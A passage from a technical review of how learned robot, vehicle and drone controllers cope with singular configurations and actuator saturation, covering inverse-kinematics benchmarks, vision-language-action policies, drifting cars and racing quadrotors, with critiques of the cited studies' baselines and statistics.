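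The plain network's collapse may be partly due to the test setup, which used each prediction as the next starting posture, so errors could accumulate. On a working arm, joint sensors measure the true posture at every step. The study is still the best evidence so far that a learned solver can pass near singular configurations without violent joint commands. The researchers did not train a version without the 400 rescue recordings, so it is unknown how much those recordings contributed.

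### A test that would separate the methods

Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee recommend that every paper on inverse kinematics report errors grouped by condition number, joint speed per unit of hand speed, failures on unfamiliar targets near singular configurations, and computing time. The list is sound, and tests that used it with harder targets and stricter scoring could settle most of the questions above.

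A six-joint arm with full-pose targets would be a better test than the Panda, because a six-joint arm's solutions are usually isolated, which leaves a solver fewer ways to avoid a difficult posture. The targets should be grouped by the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, perhaps around 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with separate sets for elbow, shoulder and wrist singularities. With 300 targets in each group, a perfect score would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

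Benchmarks also need a stricter definition of success. *Higher-Order Kinematic Derivatives for Aspect-Preserving Real-Time Numerical Inverse Kinematics* (Lloyd, 2026) points out that they usually accept any posture that reaches the target, even if the arm would have to cross a singular configuration to get there. A six-joint arm can have up to 16 such postures for one target pose. Lloyd accepts an answer only if it arrives before the controller's deadline and lies in the same aspect as the starting posture, meaning that the arm can move between the two without crossing a singular configuration. Returning no answer is a milder failure than returning one in the wrong aspect, which can make the arm lurch, because the controller can hold its last command and try again.

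The test needs a control set of well-conditioned postures that are as rare in the training data as the near-singular ones, to separate the effect of singularities from that of unfamiliar data. If IKFlow's success rate also halves on the control set, rarity is the likely cause. Training each network twice, once with extra near-singular postures and once with the same number of extra ordinary ones, would provide a second check and give all the networks the same training budget.

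Isolated targets cannot show how a solver behaves as the arm crosses a singularity, so the last part of the test has to use continuous paths into, through and out of singular configurations, first in simulation and then on hardware. Lloyd's rule doesn't fit here because a crossing may change the aspect on purpose. Instead, each path should have a required exit posture, set in advance. Every method should have the same motor limits and use the measured joint angles. The test should compare the hand's deviation from its path, its delay and the peak joint speed, with damped least squares as the baseline and its damping tuned for the same path. A learned solver that deviates less at the same delay and peak joint speed would offer a better compromise, but no published benchmark has yet shown this.

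Computing a million damped solutions offline, at 0.16 ms each, would take less than three minutes on the desktop processor that Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee used.

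## Trials of learned robot policies near singular configurations

In an offline benchmark, an inverse-kinematics solver solves for one pose and stops, whereas a closed-loop policy acts, observes the result and acts again many times a second. The policy can often correct a 5 mm error that a benchmark would count as a failure. But it also has to handle an arm that may not carry out the policy's commands, as is usual near a singular configuration.

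Few trials directly test learned policies near singular configurations. Most trials of these policies take place over a table, with the arm well bent, and measure only whether the robot finished its task. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments designed to study something else.

### One command in three action spaces

Suppose the two-link arm with 1 m links has its elbow bent 10 degrees, so the hand is 7.6 mm short of full stretch. A policy that runs ten times a second needs to move the hand 5 mm outward in its next step.

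If the policy outputs hand motions, it commands 5 mm outward and the inverse-kinematics layer computes the joint motions. An exact solver turns the elbow from 10 to 5.9 degrees, at an average of 41 degrees per second, and the shoulder half as far in the opposite direction. Damped least squares with λ = 0.1 moves the hand only 1.9 mm. If the policy commands 10 mm, no posture can achieve it, and the arm's response depends entirely on the solver. Any shortfall appears only in the policy's next camera image or joint reading.

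If the policy outputs joint targets, it outputs the 5.9 degrees directly. No step divides by sin(q/2), and the policy cannot command a point beyond the arm's reach, because every set of joint angles within the end stops is a possible posture, though the arm may collide with something. But the network has to coordinate the joints. If the elbow target is off by 1 degree and the shoulder target is correct, the hand's reach changes by less than 1 mm but the hand lands 17 mm to the side.

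With a speed limit of 25 degrees per second, the elbow can turn only 2.5 of the 4.1 degrees it needs in this step. If the software slows both joints in proportion, the hand moves 3.3 mm outward and catches up later. If it clips each joint separately, the shoulder completes its turn but the elbow does not, and the hand ends up 2.9 cm to the side. Switching from hand motions to joint targets does not fix this, because the speed limits still apply.

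A policy that outputs torques needs no inverse either, but the effect of each torque changes quickly as the arm straightens. If the elbow accelerates at 10 rad/s² and the shoulder compensates, the hand accelerates outward at 0.87 m/s² with the elbow at 10 degrees, but at only 0.087 m/s² at 1 degree. When the hand presses against a wall, however, the same error in elbow torque changes the contact force about ten times as much at 1 degree as at 10 degrees. A policy trained only in free space could therefore push far too hard on first contact. This argument is based on geometry rather than trials. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* that researchers rarely train high-level manipulation policies on torques because such policies need too much data.

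### What vision-language-action models send to the arm

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *SPACE* (2026) lists four common action spaces for policies that learn from demonstrations. They differ in whether the policy controls the joints or the hand, and in whether it outputs a target (an "absolute" action) or a change (a "delta" action).

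*StairVLA* (Yuan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement on a six-joint AgileX PiperX arm. The policy outputs a change in the hand's position and orientation plus a gripper setting, and a local inverse-kinematics routine converts the resulting hand pose to joint targets. For safety and consistency, the researchers limit each step to 0.05 m and 0.20 rad, and each joint to 25 degrees per second.

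The joint limit is much stricter than the rotation limit. In the fruit-sorting trials, the policy issued eight actions a second, so the rotation limit would let the hand turn at 92 degrees per second, nearly four times as fast as any single joint may turn. The joint limit is low enough to prevent violent joint motion near a singular configuration, whatever the inverse-kinematics routine outputs, but it also slows the arm. If the hand has to wait at a wrist singularity while two joints turn 90 degrees each, it waits 3.6 seconds, or about 29 actions. StairVLA's large model makes a new plan only every 24 actions, while a smaller network adjusts the plan every eight. The arm could therefore still be crossing the singularity when the plan that started the crossing ends.

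Near a singularity, the relation between commands and motion can also differ from the one a policy has learned. *SPACE* points out that robots often move less than commanded, so a command has to be larger than the intended motion. A policy can learn the usual shortfall from its demonstrations. But with damped least squares the shortfall grows as the arm straightens, so a correction learned with a bent elbow would be much too small at the edge of the workspace.

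Reports of actual failures are brief. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) reports that its policy, which outputs hand poses, occasionally fails at unreachable poses or kinematic singularities. It also describes the opposite problem in π0, a Physical Intelligence model that outputs joint-space actions. π0 frequently failed to close a box, which the paper attributes to joint-space actions generalising poorly when poses change. The paper gives no count of singular configurations for either observation.

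Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GAE*, tried sending a vision-language model's predicted hand waypoints straight to inverse kinematics. This worked reasonably well for simple tasks in open space, but small errors in the waypoints could lead to infeasible joint solutions or unstable motion. Adding a learned network that refined the waypoints gave much better results. The network uses a depth camera's view of the surroundings, which helps it avoid obstacles and correct bad waypoints. But it also outputs hand poses, so it is still subject to the arm's geometry, and the improvement does not show that learning overcomes singular configurations.

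In all these systems, a conventional controller still drives the motors. Feng and colleagues call a position-based low-level controller standard practice, so even a "joint-level" policy usually sets a target position for each joint, and the low-level controller determines the torque. The arms are commercial products, but the policies are research software. The trials show that a buyer can run a learned joint-level policy on such hardware, but not that factories or warehouses do so.

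### Action spaces compared on the same tasks

Feng and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 13,000 runs on real robots and over 500 trained models. AgileX arms touched a cube, picked up a cup, put it down elsewhere, and performed a two-armed transfer. Object positions covered a 6 by 6 grid in both training and testing. The researchers also used ten simulated tasks. They trained each policy either by regression, which minimises squared error, or by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that can represent several answers.

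| Average score | Hand, absolute | Hand, delta | Joint, absolute | Joint, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Joint actions scored higher in every pairing. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because a joint policy avoids the numerical problems of inverse kinematics, and because a model that can represent several answers is better at handling the complicated joint-space targets.

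The table only partly supports the second reason. With delta actions, the joint policy's lead grows from 1.3 points under regression to 5.1 under flow matching. With absolute actions, the lead is 7.8 points under regression and 7.7 under flow matching, so the better model made almost no difference. The 5.1-point lead also has an uncertainty of about 2.8 points, based on the standard errors in the paper. Changing from absolute to delta actions improved scores by at least 8 points in every case, more than changing from hand to joint actions did in any case.

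The main results do not group runs by the arm's distance from a singular configuration. The joint policies could have performed better because inverse kinematics failed at the far corners of the grid, or for reasons unrelated to singularities. Recording the smallest singular value during each run would do much to settle this, and it can be computed from the joint angles the robots already report.

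The experiments did show one way that small errors add up. Recent policies output a sequence of actions at once, and each delta action can be relative to either the previous action or the arm's state at the start of the sequence. When actions are relative to the previous one, errors accumulate and the worst-case error grows by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π over *k* actions, or about 19 for 30 actions, whereas it does not grow when they are relative to the starting state. Using the starting state scored about 10 points higher on average. It should also help near a singular configuration, because each new sequence begins from the arm's actual position.

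Hand actions did better when the researchers trained on two different arms together or adapted π0 to a new task, probably because "move 5 mm outward" means the same thing on any arm, unlike "turn joint 3 by 4 degrees". Developers who want one model for many robots therefore have a good reason to keep the inverse-kinematics layer, even though singular configurations come with it.

### A policy trained at the edge of the workspace

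One trial deliberately sent a learned policy to a singular configuration. Guptasarma and colleagues ran a diffusion policy on the seven-joint xArm7, with J-PARSE as the layer beneath it. J-PARSE is their method for slowing an arm in directions where it is losing the ability to move. The training data were 74 successful demonstrations in which a person used a joystick to make the arm pick up a green cup near the limit of the arm's reach and put it down in a set area. This task takes the arm into a singular configuration and out again. The cup's position varied by up to 5 cm across demonstrations.

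The policy received a camera image and the pose of the robot's hand, and output a target hand pose ten times a second. Software converted each target pose to a hand velocity, and J-PARSE converted that velocity to joint speeds. The robot picked up the cup and finished the task in all five trials.

Five successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55% (a one-sided 95% bound, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). More trials would narrow the range, but the lack of a comparison matters more. Guptasarma and colleagues did not run the policy with damped least squares or with the manufacturer's controller. The manufacturer's controller had failed on a similar cup task, but a person was driving the arm with a joystick then, and a person may push harder at the edge than a policy trained on smooth demonstrations.

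Even a small comparison with another controller could have been informative. If the same policy had failed all five trials with that controller, a difference that large would arise by chance only once in 252 times. However, the operators recorded their demonstrations with J-PARSE running, so the policy learned from motions that already included J-PARSE's slowdown. A fair test of damped least squares would use demonstrations recorded with that method.

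The trial shows that imitation learning can work through a singular configuration when a suitable layer handles the joint speeds. Guptasarma and colleagues note that leading robot policies do not address singular configurations, and that earlier learning work that did had the robot avoid them. Their policy covered one cup at one part of the edge, and they leave objects in other singular regions to future work.

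### Replacing the inverse-kinematics layer

The layer beneath the policy can also be learned. In *PolicyIK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). In simulation, the network takes the joint angles and the error in the hand's pose as input and outputs a small change to the joint targets thirty times a second. A fixed controller then moves the joints.

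Most of PolicyIK's design is meant to improve precision. Gravity makes a real arm sag below its target, so holding a pose requires joint targets slightly different from the desired joint angles. PolicyIK can maintain this offset because it accumulates its changes to the joint targets. Its inputs include the gap between target and measured joint angles, and the pose error at two scales, one covering errors up to 1 cm and the other up to half a millimetre. It also takes smaller steps near the goal.

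In simulation, PolicyIK brought a seven-joint arm to within 1 mm and 0.2 degrees of its target on 93.5% of new tasks in one attempt, and on 98.9% when a fixed procedure allowed further attempts. It carried out the hand commands of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, with 95.7% success on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. On a physical arm, it beat four classical controllers at reaching and holding a pose.

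A reward for immediate progress would discourage detours like the one that frees Mamunuzzaman and Mareczek's planar arm from its folded, singular posture. PolicyIK's reward includes a bonus for each new best accuracy and a penalty for slipping back from it, but the penalty stops growing at 3 mm or 0.6 degrees. A long detour therefore incurs no larger a penalty per step than a small drift, and the researchers chose the cap with such changes of posture in mind.

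The main results do not show whether PolicyIK handles singular configurations better than damping does. Every goal came from a posture the arm could reach, and the test scored only the last second of each attempt, not the path to the goal. That scoring suits picking up an object but not painting a line, where the path matters. PolicyIK's advantage on hardware may come mainly from correcting the sag rather than from handling singular configurations. Comparing it with a classical controller that also accumulates its error would help show whether this is so.

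### Rewards that penalise singular configurations

Some researchers put the arm's distance from a singular configuration into the reward itself. Chen and Wu (2026), in *Intelligent Singularity Avoidance in UR10 Robotic Arm Path Planning*, trained a policy for the six-joint UR10 with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy receives the joint positions, the target and measures of singularity, and outputs joint speeds. Its reward is

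R = distance term + success bonus + progress bonus − singularity penalty − speed penalty

A separate safety system applies 45 fuzzy-logic rules, which use graded categories instead of sharp limits. One rule triggers an emergency stop when manipulability is very low and the joints are moving fast. The system also has fixed thresholds for the condition number. It halves the speed above 50, cuts it to a tenth above 100 (or stops the arm if the joints are moving fast) and stops the arm above 500.

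Chen and Wu report 90% success in simulation and no emergency stops during training. But they do not compare the policy with the rules alone, with damped least squares or with a policy trained without the penalty. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether the penalty kept the arm away from singular configurations or whether reaching the targets seldom took it near them.

The paper states that the robot reached its target in a demonstration in URSim, the manufacturer's simulator. However, the paper's coordinates put the target at (0.200, −0.200, 1.200) m and the hand's final position at (0.101, −0.278, 1.481) m, which is 31 cm away. The paper also calls this simulated demonstration "real-world validation".

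The safety monitor may also check the arm too infrequently, normally once every 100 milliseconds. On the two-link arm, the condition number passes 50 at an elbow angle of 5.7 degrees and 500 at 0.6 degrees. At 3 rad/s the elbow moves between those angles in 30 milliseconds, so it could pass all the thresholds between two checks.

In *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, Lam and Chhabra (2025) simulated a seven-joint KUKA iiwa on a free-floating spacecraft. When the arm moves, the spacecraft moves the other way, so the Jacobian has to include the masses of both, and its singular configurations depend on those masses as well as on the arm's posture. The policy, trained with the TD3 algorithm, outputs hand velocities. Its reward falls with distance from the capture point, rises on contact, and drops by a fixed amount whenever manipulability is below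 a threshold.

Beneath the policy, a conventional controller also protects manipulability. It uses the arm's spare joint to move towards more flexible postures, and below a threshold m₀ it adds a repulsive push derived from the potential

½(1 − m₀/m)²

where *m* is the manipulability. The slope of this potential grows roughly as 1/m³ close to a singular configuration. At a tenth of the threshold it is 225 times as steep as at half the threshold. Such a steep barrier will stop the arm in a simulation, but a real motor would saturate long before it delivered the full push.

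The policy learned to follow a capture point moving at 2 cm per second and, in a second task, to reach around an obstacle to a stationary one. Lam and Chhabra ran each task four times and plotted reward and success. They did not report manipulability during the runs or remove the penalty or the controller's protection to see what each contributed. If the controller works as intended, it may keep the arm above the penalty's threshold, so the policy would rarely incur the penalty. The arm always started in a flexible posture with the capture point within reach.

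Neither study shows that a manipulability reward teaches a policy anything useful. Such a reward also discourages the policy from using the last few centimetres of the workspace, because the reward is lower near full stretch. That may be sensible for debris capture, where a spacecraft can move closer, but it would have been wrong for the policy that fetched the green cup.

### Locked and stiff joints

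A broken joint also reduces control authority, and researchers have tested this much more thoroughly than singular configurations. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a seven-joint Franka Panda arm in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The vision-language-action model π0.5 completed 96.6% of tasks with a healthy arm and an average of 48.4% with one joint locked, though the result depended heavily on which joint was locked.

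| Locked joint, counted from the base | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 4 (elbow) | 5.1% |
| 5 | 85.2% |
| 6 | 86.9% |
| 7 | 66.7% |

A locked joint restricts the hand differently from a singular configuration. Locking a joint removes one of the seven columns of the Panda's Jacobian, but the hand may still be able to move in all six directions with the remaining six columns, though it certainly loses range. At a singular configuration, every joint can still turn, but the hand loses at least one direction of motion until the arm leaves that configuration.

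The elbow is the closest to an exception. Locking it fixes the distance from the shoulder to the wrist, as happens for an instant when an elbow is perfectly straight. The 5.1% success rate with the elbow locked shows how much these tasks depend on that one direction of motion, but it provides little evidence of how a policy would perform if it lost that motion for only half a second.

Two of the other experiments by Jo and colleagues are more relevant. In one, they locked a joint for part of a run and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task, even though the arm worked normally again. Crossing a singular configuration slowly could have a similar effect by leaving the arm in a position that was rare in training. In the other, they increased the friction in one joint. The arm could still reach every posture, but average success fell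 to 55.1% at the highest setting. A policy can therefore fail because the arm responds differently, even when the arm has not lost any direction of motion.

Better inverse kinematics did not help. The researchers gave a constrained solver perfect knowledge of which joint was locked, so that it could bring the hand as close as possible to the pose the policy commanded. Average success was 46.8%, slightly worse than with no correction. They attribute this to small leftover errors and changes of posture that gradually carry the arm away from the situations the policy was trained on. If they are right, a policy may still fail a few seconds after a correction layer has handled each step well near a singular configuration.

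Their own remedy, a small network called J-PARC (unrelated to J-PARSE), infers the fault from recent joint motion and adjusts the hand's commanded translation. It raised average success with a locked joint to 55.2%, but success stayed at zero when joint 2 was locked.

*SPINDLE* (Mohsen, Elkaffash and colleagues, 2026) corrects the hand's motion without identifying a fault. After each action, the software compares the hand's measured motion with the motion it predicted and adds any shortfall to the next command. In simulations with weakened actuators, this raised the success rate by 24 to 32 percentage points. In 240 trials on a physical six-joint arm, it raised the rate of successful placements from 45% to 55%.

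Adding missing motion to the next command, as SPINDLE does, is a good way to correct for friction but questionable at a singular configuration. If friction absorbs a fifth of the motion, a larger command makes up for it. If the hand cannot move outward at all, SPINDLE adds the entire outward command to the next one. When the policy repeatedly outputs 5 mm, the commands sent to the arm become 5, 10, 15 mm and so on, until they reach SPINDLE's limit on corrections. An undamped inverse-kinematics layer would turn those growing commands into growing joint speeds. Mohsen and colleagues did not test this case. A corrector of this kind could avoid the problem by ignoring any shortfall in a direction where the arm's singular value is small.

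Fast joint motion alone does not prove that an arm reached a singular configuration. In simulated tests reported in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026), vision-language-action models drove a joint past its speed limit in up to 92.7% of episodes when a camera image froze. With working cameras, no joint exceeded its limit in any episode. This suggests that ordinary benchmark tasks seldom lead to violent motion of any kind, which would help explain why singular configurations get so little attention in papers on these models. It does not show how the models behave when reaching for a shelf at the limit of the robot's reach.

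### Straight knees

A humanoid's leg has the same geometry as the two-link arm, with the hip, knee and ankle corresponding to the shoulder, elbow and hand, so the leg is singular when the knee is straight. People straighten their knees at every step, but many humanoids with model-based controllers have kept theirs bent throughout each step.

Walking robots often keep their knees bent, partly because of the inverse kinematics and partly because simplified models of walking keep the hips at a constant height. If a leg has a thigh and shin of 0.4 m each and the foot lands 0.25 m ahead of the hip, the hip can be at most 0.76 m above the ground, with the leg fully straight. If the hip stays at that height, the knee has to bend by 36 degrees when the hip passes over the foot. A controller that also avoids the singular configuration at landing, where the leg is straight, has to bend the knee further.

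A legged robot's knee motor has to supply more torque to support the body when the knee is more bent. If a 60 kg robot stands on one leg with its hip above its ankle, the motor supplies about 73 N·m with the knee bent by 36 degrees and about 10 N·m at 5 degrees. But the knee has less control over the hip's height when the leg is straighter. Raising the hip at 0.1 m/s requires a knee speed of 0.8 rad/s at 36 degrees and 5.7 rad/s at 5 degrees.

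Learned walking controllers commonly output joint targets and never calculate an inverse for the leg, so a straight knee does not cause a runaway command. The hips can rise and fall by about 4 cm, as they would on a stiff leg, and the knee can straighten when that saves effort. The controller still can't use a knee that is already straight to raise the hip. It has to use the ankle or the other leg, or bend the knee first.

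Straighter legs alone are weak evidence that learning handles singular configurations better. A model-based controller can also walk with straight legs if the leg's geometry sets the hip height instead of a fixed target. A learned controller may keep the knees bent if its reward or training examples favour a crouch. A fair comparison would run both types of controller on the same robot at the same speed, and measure the knee angle as the hip passes over the foot, the knee torque, the energy used per metre and the largest push from which the robot can recover. The push test matters because a straight leg saves energy but reduces the control authority that a robot needs when it stumbles.

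## Learned control of vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft at their limits

A straight knee loses control authority because of its geometry. Spacecraft that steer with gyroscopes can lose it for the same reason, when their Jacobian loses rank as an arm's does. Cars and drones more often lose it through saturation. The cause matters to a learned controller because joint angles show exactly how close an arm is to a singular configuration, but no ordinary sensor measures how much more grip a car's tires have.

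### One budget of grip

A tyre pushes a car forwards, backwards and sideways through the same patch of rubber, so braking uses up grip that steering may need. The simplest model treats the whole car as one tyre and limits the combined acceleration:

√(a_brake² + a_turn²) ≤ G

Suppose G is 8.8 m/s², roughly what dry tarmac allows. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² then has √(8.8² − 8²) = 3.7 m/s² left for turning. At 20 m/s, its minimum turning radius rises from 45 m without braking to 109 m. If it brakes half as hard, at 4 m/s², it has 7.8 m/s² left for turning and a minimum radius of 51 m.

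Tyre force comes from slip, the mismatch between a tyre's motion and free rolling. Force rises with slip up to a peak, then usually falls. At the peak, more slip in the same direction adds no force, so a controller can redirect the force between sideways and lengthways but cannot increase it. The matrix that maps small changes in slip to changes in force loses rank there, as the Jacobian of a robot arm does when the arm is fully straight. In practice this is still saturation, because reducing the slip restores the margin. The peak moves with the road surface and the tyre, so the car's computer has to estimate where it is.

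Vehicle models have another singularity, at standstill. The usual formula for lengthways slip is

(wheel surface speed − forward speed) / forward speed

If the wheel's surface moves 0.1 m/s faster than the car, the slip is 1% at 10 m/s and 100% at 0.1 m/s. The formula divides by the car's forward speed, so it divides by zero when the car is at rest. The formula for sideways slip has the same denominator. This singularity is only in the model, since a real tyre can hold a parked car on a hill. A controller that relies on the calculated slip may still react violently at walking pace. Both formulas also divide by zero when a car slides exactly sideways at any speed, because its forward speed is zero.

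Steering does lose authority at standstill, for a different reason. A rolling car's turning rate is proportional to its speed, so turning the front wheels of a stationary car does not change its heading, and changing the formula does not fix this.

### Learned drifting

In a drift, the driver saturates the rear tyres on purpose and steers the front wheels into the slide. The rear tyres have no spare grip, but the driver can still redirect their force with the throttle, and the front tyres can still steer.

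Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to drift two full-size cars, a modified Toyota Supra and a nearly standard Lexus LC 500. They first fitted a neural-network model of each car to recorded drifting attempts, 17 for the Supra and 21 for the Lexus, each 10 to 60 seconds long. In the model, one network predicts the total force of the rear tyres and another splits it between the two directions, so the two directions always share one force budget. They then trained the policies on 2,048 simulated cars at once with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Chen and Wu used for their robot arm. The policies ran on the real cars without further training.

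The reward includes the energy the rear tyres dissipate, calculated as tyre force times sliding speed, so a policy gets more reward by keeping those tyres saturated. Other terms reward progress and passing close to set waypoints, and penalise jerky control and driving near the track's edge.

The Supra reached sideslip angles (the angle between where a car points and where it is going) of up to 63 degrees, and the Lexus reached 45 degrees. The Supra missed its waypoints by an average of 17 cm on a circular track, 39 cm on half a figure of eight and 38 cm on a slalom. A policy trained on random waypoints also handled a new arrangement in three runs on the Supra, with average misses of 27 and 18 cm.

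These results are impressive for a car sliding within half a metre of the track edge in places, but the baseline is weak. Djeumou and colleagues compare the Supra's sideslip with published figures for an earlier model-based controller, whose sideslip was about 15 degrees smaller on the same circular track. The new policy was rewarded for sliding, so a larger angle does not by itself mean better control. The earlier controller also did not have to hit waypoints.

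On the circular track, the Supra's recorded steering angle reached its limit of 0.75 rad (43 degrees), so the car had no countersteer left if the slide grew. The experiment measured success, sideslip, steering and engine torque, but not how much more force the tyres could have produced.

In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) transferred reinforcement-learning policies from simulation to a 1/10-scale car with separate speed control for each of its four wheels. The car drifted in steady circles, changed direction and followed paths of varying curvature. *At the Limit* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter tracking and higher success rates from flow policies, which can represent several good actions at once. Its results on circles and figures of eight come only from simulation, using a digital twin of a small race car.

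An explicit optimiser can also choose the car's actions using a learned model of the car. Toyota Research Institute's *Video Friday* reports that tyre models learned from less than three minutes of driving improved a Supra's tracking fourfold in 2023. This arrangement makes the controller easier to update when the tyres change.

### Rotors at full thrust and at none

A quadrotor uses its four motors both to hold itself up and to turn. To roll without climbing or sinking, it speeds up the rotors on one side and slows those on the other by the same amount of thrust. If every rotor is at a fraction *x* of its maximum thrust, the largest change available is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*. This falls from 0.5 at half thrust to 0.1 at 90%, so at 90% the drone has a fifth of the turning moment available at half thrust.

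When a command exceeds a drone motor's full power, the software needs a rule for which part of the commanded motion to give up. A common rule subtracts the largest excess from all four motor commands. If the commands are 90, 90, 110 and 110% of full power, the motors receive 80, 80, 100 and 100%. This roughly preserves the difference that turns the drone, but total power falls by a tenth and the drone drops below its path.

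A true singularity also occurs at the other end of the range, where thrust is zero. Ordinary rotors push only along the drone's own axis, so the whole drone has to tilt to push sideways. If *T* is the thrust per unit of mass, tilting by a small angle changes the sideways acceleration by *T* times that angle, so tilting has no effect when *T* is zero. The matrix from thrust and tilt to acceleration then has two zero singular values, and the drone can accelerate only along its current axis until it turns.

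A drone's position controller runs into this problem when its target calls for free fall, because the less thrust the drone has, the faster it must tilt to change its sideways acceleration. To change that acceleration at 5 m/s³, it must tilt at about 0.5 rad/s at hover thrust, but at 50 rad/s when thrust per unit mass is 0.1 m/s². *Practical Complete Tracking Through Gimbaled Unidirectional Actuation with Application to Multirotor UAVs* (2026) finds that earlier controllers assume free fall never happens, exclude it from the allowed paths or switch off the terms that grow without bound. It proposes another way to handle the singularity at zero thrust and gives an example in simulation.

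### Networks that command the motors

Most racing policies output a total thrust and three turning rates, and a conventional inner loop converts these to motor commands. That loop needs some spare motor power to correct disturbances, so engineers limit the policy's commands. A network that commands the motors directly has no reserved margin. *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) notes that this matters most in racing because the rotors saturate more as a flight gets closer to the fastest possible.

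*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct and inner-loop designs on a small Parrot Bebop drone. The researchers trained both networks with PPO. They limited the inner-loop design to 3 rad/s on each turning rate and 15 m/s² on thrust, based on the fastest stable flight they could achieve with it. In simulation, the direct network finished six laps in 15.75 s, 1.39 s ahead of the inner-loop network.

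On the real drone, the direct network averaged 17.35 s and the inner loop 17.40 s, over five flights each. The difference of 0.05 s has a standard error of about 0.1 s, so these flights show no reliable advantage. The 0.17 s lead in the paper's abstract comes from comparing only the fastest flight of each. The recorded motor speeds differed from the model's, which may explain why the simulated advantage disappeared.

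*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose neural network commands the motors directly. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's own flight controller. Using one camera and motion sensors, the drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It reached 28 m/s.

None of the three humans has a finishing time in the heat against the network, and neither drone has one in the final. But the network was clearly fast. It finished its earlier heats in 17.18 and 16.59 s, while two of the humans took 19.7 to 24.1 s in their other heats.

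The competition also shows a trade-off between speed and reliability. The most reliable network took about 23 s and completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and most of its mishaps came from development or hardware problems. A faster network took about 17 s and completed five of seven. It crashed in the other two because the accelerometer saturated at 16 g, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its own motion. The network completed two of four flights before the team replaced the saturated readings with a model's predictions, and all three flights afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, but replaying the failed flights with the correction reproduced the crash path that the original estimate had missed.

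Bahnam and colleagues compared the forces, moments and motor speeds on their fastest lap with the training model. But they did not fly a version with an inner loop on the same track. The victory depended on the camera, estimator, network and airframe together, so it does not show how much direct motor commands contributed. *SkyDreamer* (2025) also argues that direct motor commands may allow faster flight than an inner loop does.

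### Giving a drone more authority

The most informative drone experiment varied the drone's control authority. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) tested three policies on a 38 g quadrotor whose firmware normally caps the requested thrust at 0.73 N. One policy had the standard cap. The other two had the same motors but a cap of 0.92 N, and one of them also received a reading of the battery voltage. All three were trained with PPO in a simulator that included the battery, and all kept a conventional inner loop.

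A battery's voltage falls as it drains and drops further under load, so full throttle gives less thrust near the end of a flight than at the start.

The drones had to follow a circle of 1 m radius. An ideal drone of mass *m* at speed *v* on a circle of radius *r* needs a thrust of

m √(g² + (v²/r)²)

which is 0.57 N at 3.36 m/s, 0.67 N at 3.84 m/s and 0.73 N at 4.08 m/s. The fastest circle therefore uses up the whole of the standard cap before any allowance for drag or correction. The researchers made 50 circle flights, five or six per condition, and 27 races round a course of 12 virtual gates.

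| Result on the real drone | Standard cap | Higher cap | Higher cap and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error at 3.84 m/s | 14.3 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Time for 20 laps | 106.2 s | 99.8 s | 95.2 s |

At 3.36 m/s, where there is thrust to spare, all three policies had errors of about 4 cm. At 3.84 m/s, the higher cap accounted for most of the difference between them, and in the races it saved more time than the voltage reading did. At 4.08 m/s, however, the policy with the higher cap and no voltage reading did worse than the one with the standard cap, while the policy with both the higher cap and the voltage reading did best.

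Extra control authority can therefore make a policy perform worse if it lacks a good measure of how much is available. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues replayed the poor flights in their simulator and found that the real motors had saturated more than the simulated ones, while the policy had commanded less total thrust. They do not identify the cause. The change that raised the cap also made the inner loop's attitude corrections 25% larger, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the higher cap.

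In a separate test, run only in simulation, the policy received a voltage recording from the wrong battery. A drone with a full battery that received readings from a drained one tracked the fast circles much worse. Racing was less affected, with lap times rising by 1.8% in one direction and about zero in the other. The policy therefore uses the reading, but how much the reading matters depends on the task. Because no classical controller flew in these trials, they show the value of control authority and information to a learned policy, but not whether learned control is better than classical control.

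### Outside the training range

Learned controllers work near saturation partly because they are trained there. Djeumou and colleagues reward the policy for sliding, and a racing reward encourages speed. It is hard to say how much this training helps, since none of these trials compares the same network trained near the limit and away from it. The harm from training on the wrong limit is much clearer.

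The Lexus used two types of tyre. A policy trained only on a model of the second type often spun out or left the track when the car was fitted with the first, but a policy trained on a model of both types drifted on either without spinning. It was more cautious and less accurate on the second type, for which the researchers had half as much driving data.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, studied the same problem in drones by randomly varying the physical parameters during training (domain randomisation). They used two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger, and its motors spin 50% faster. They trained some networks for one drone, varying each parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30%, and a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones.

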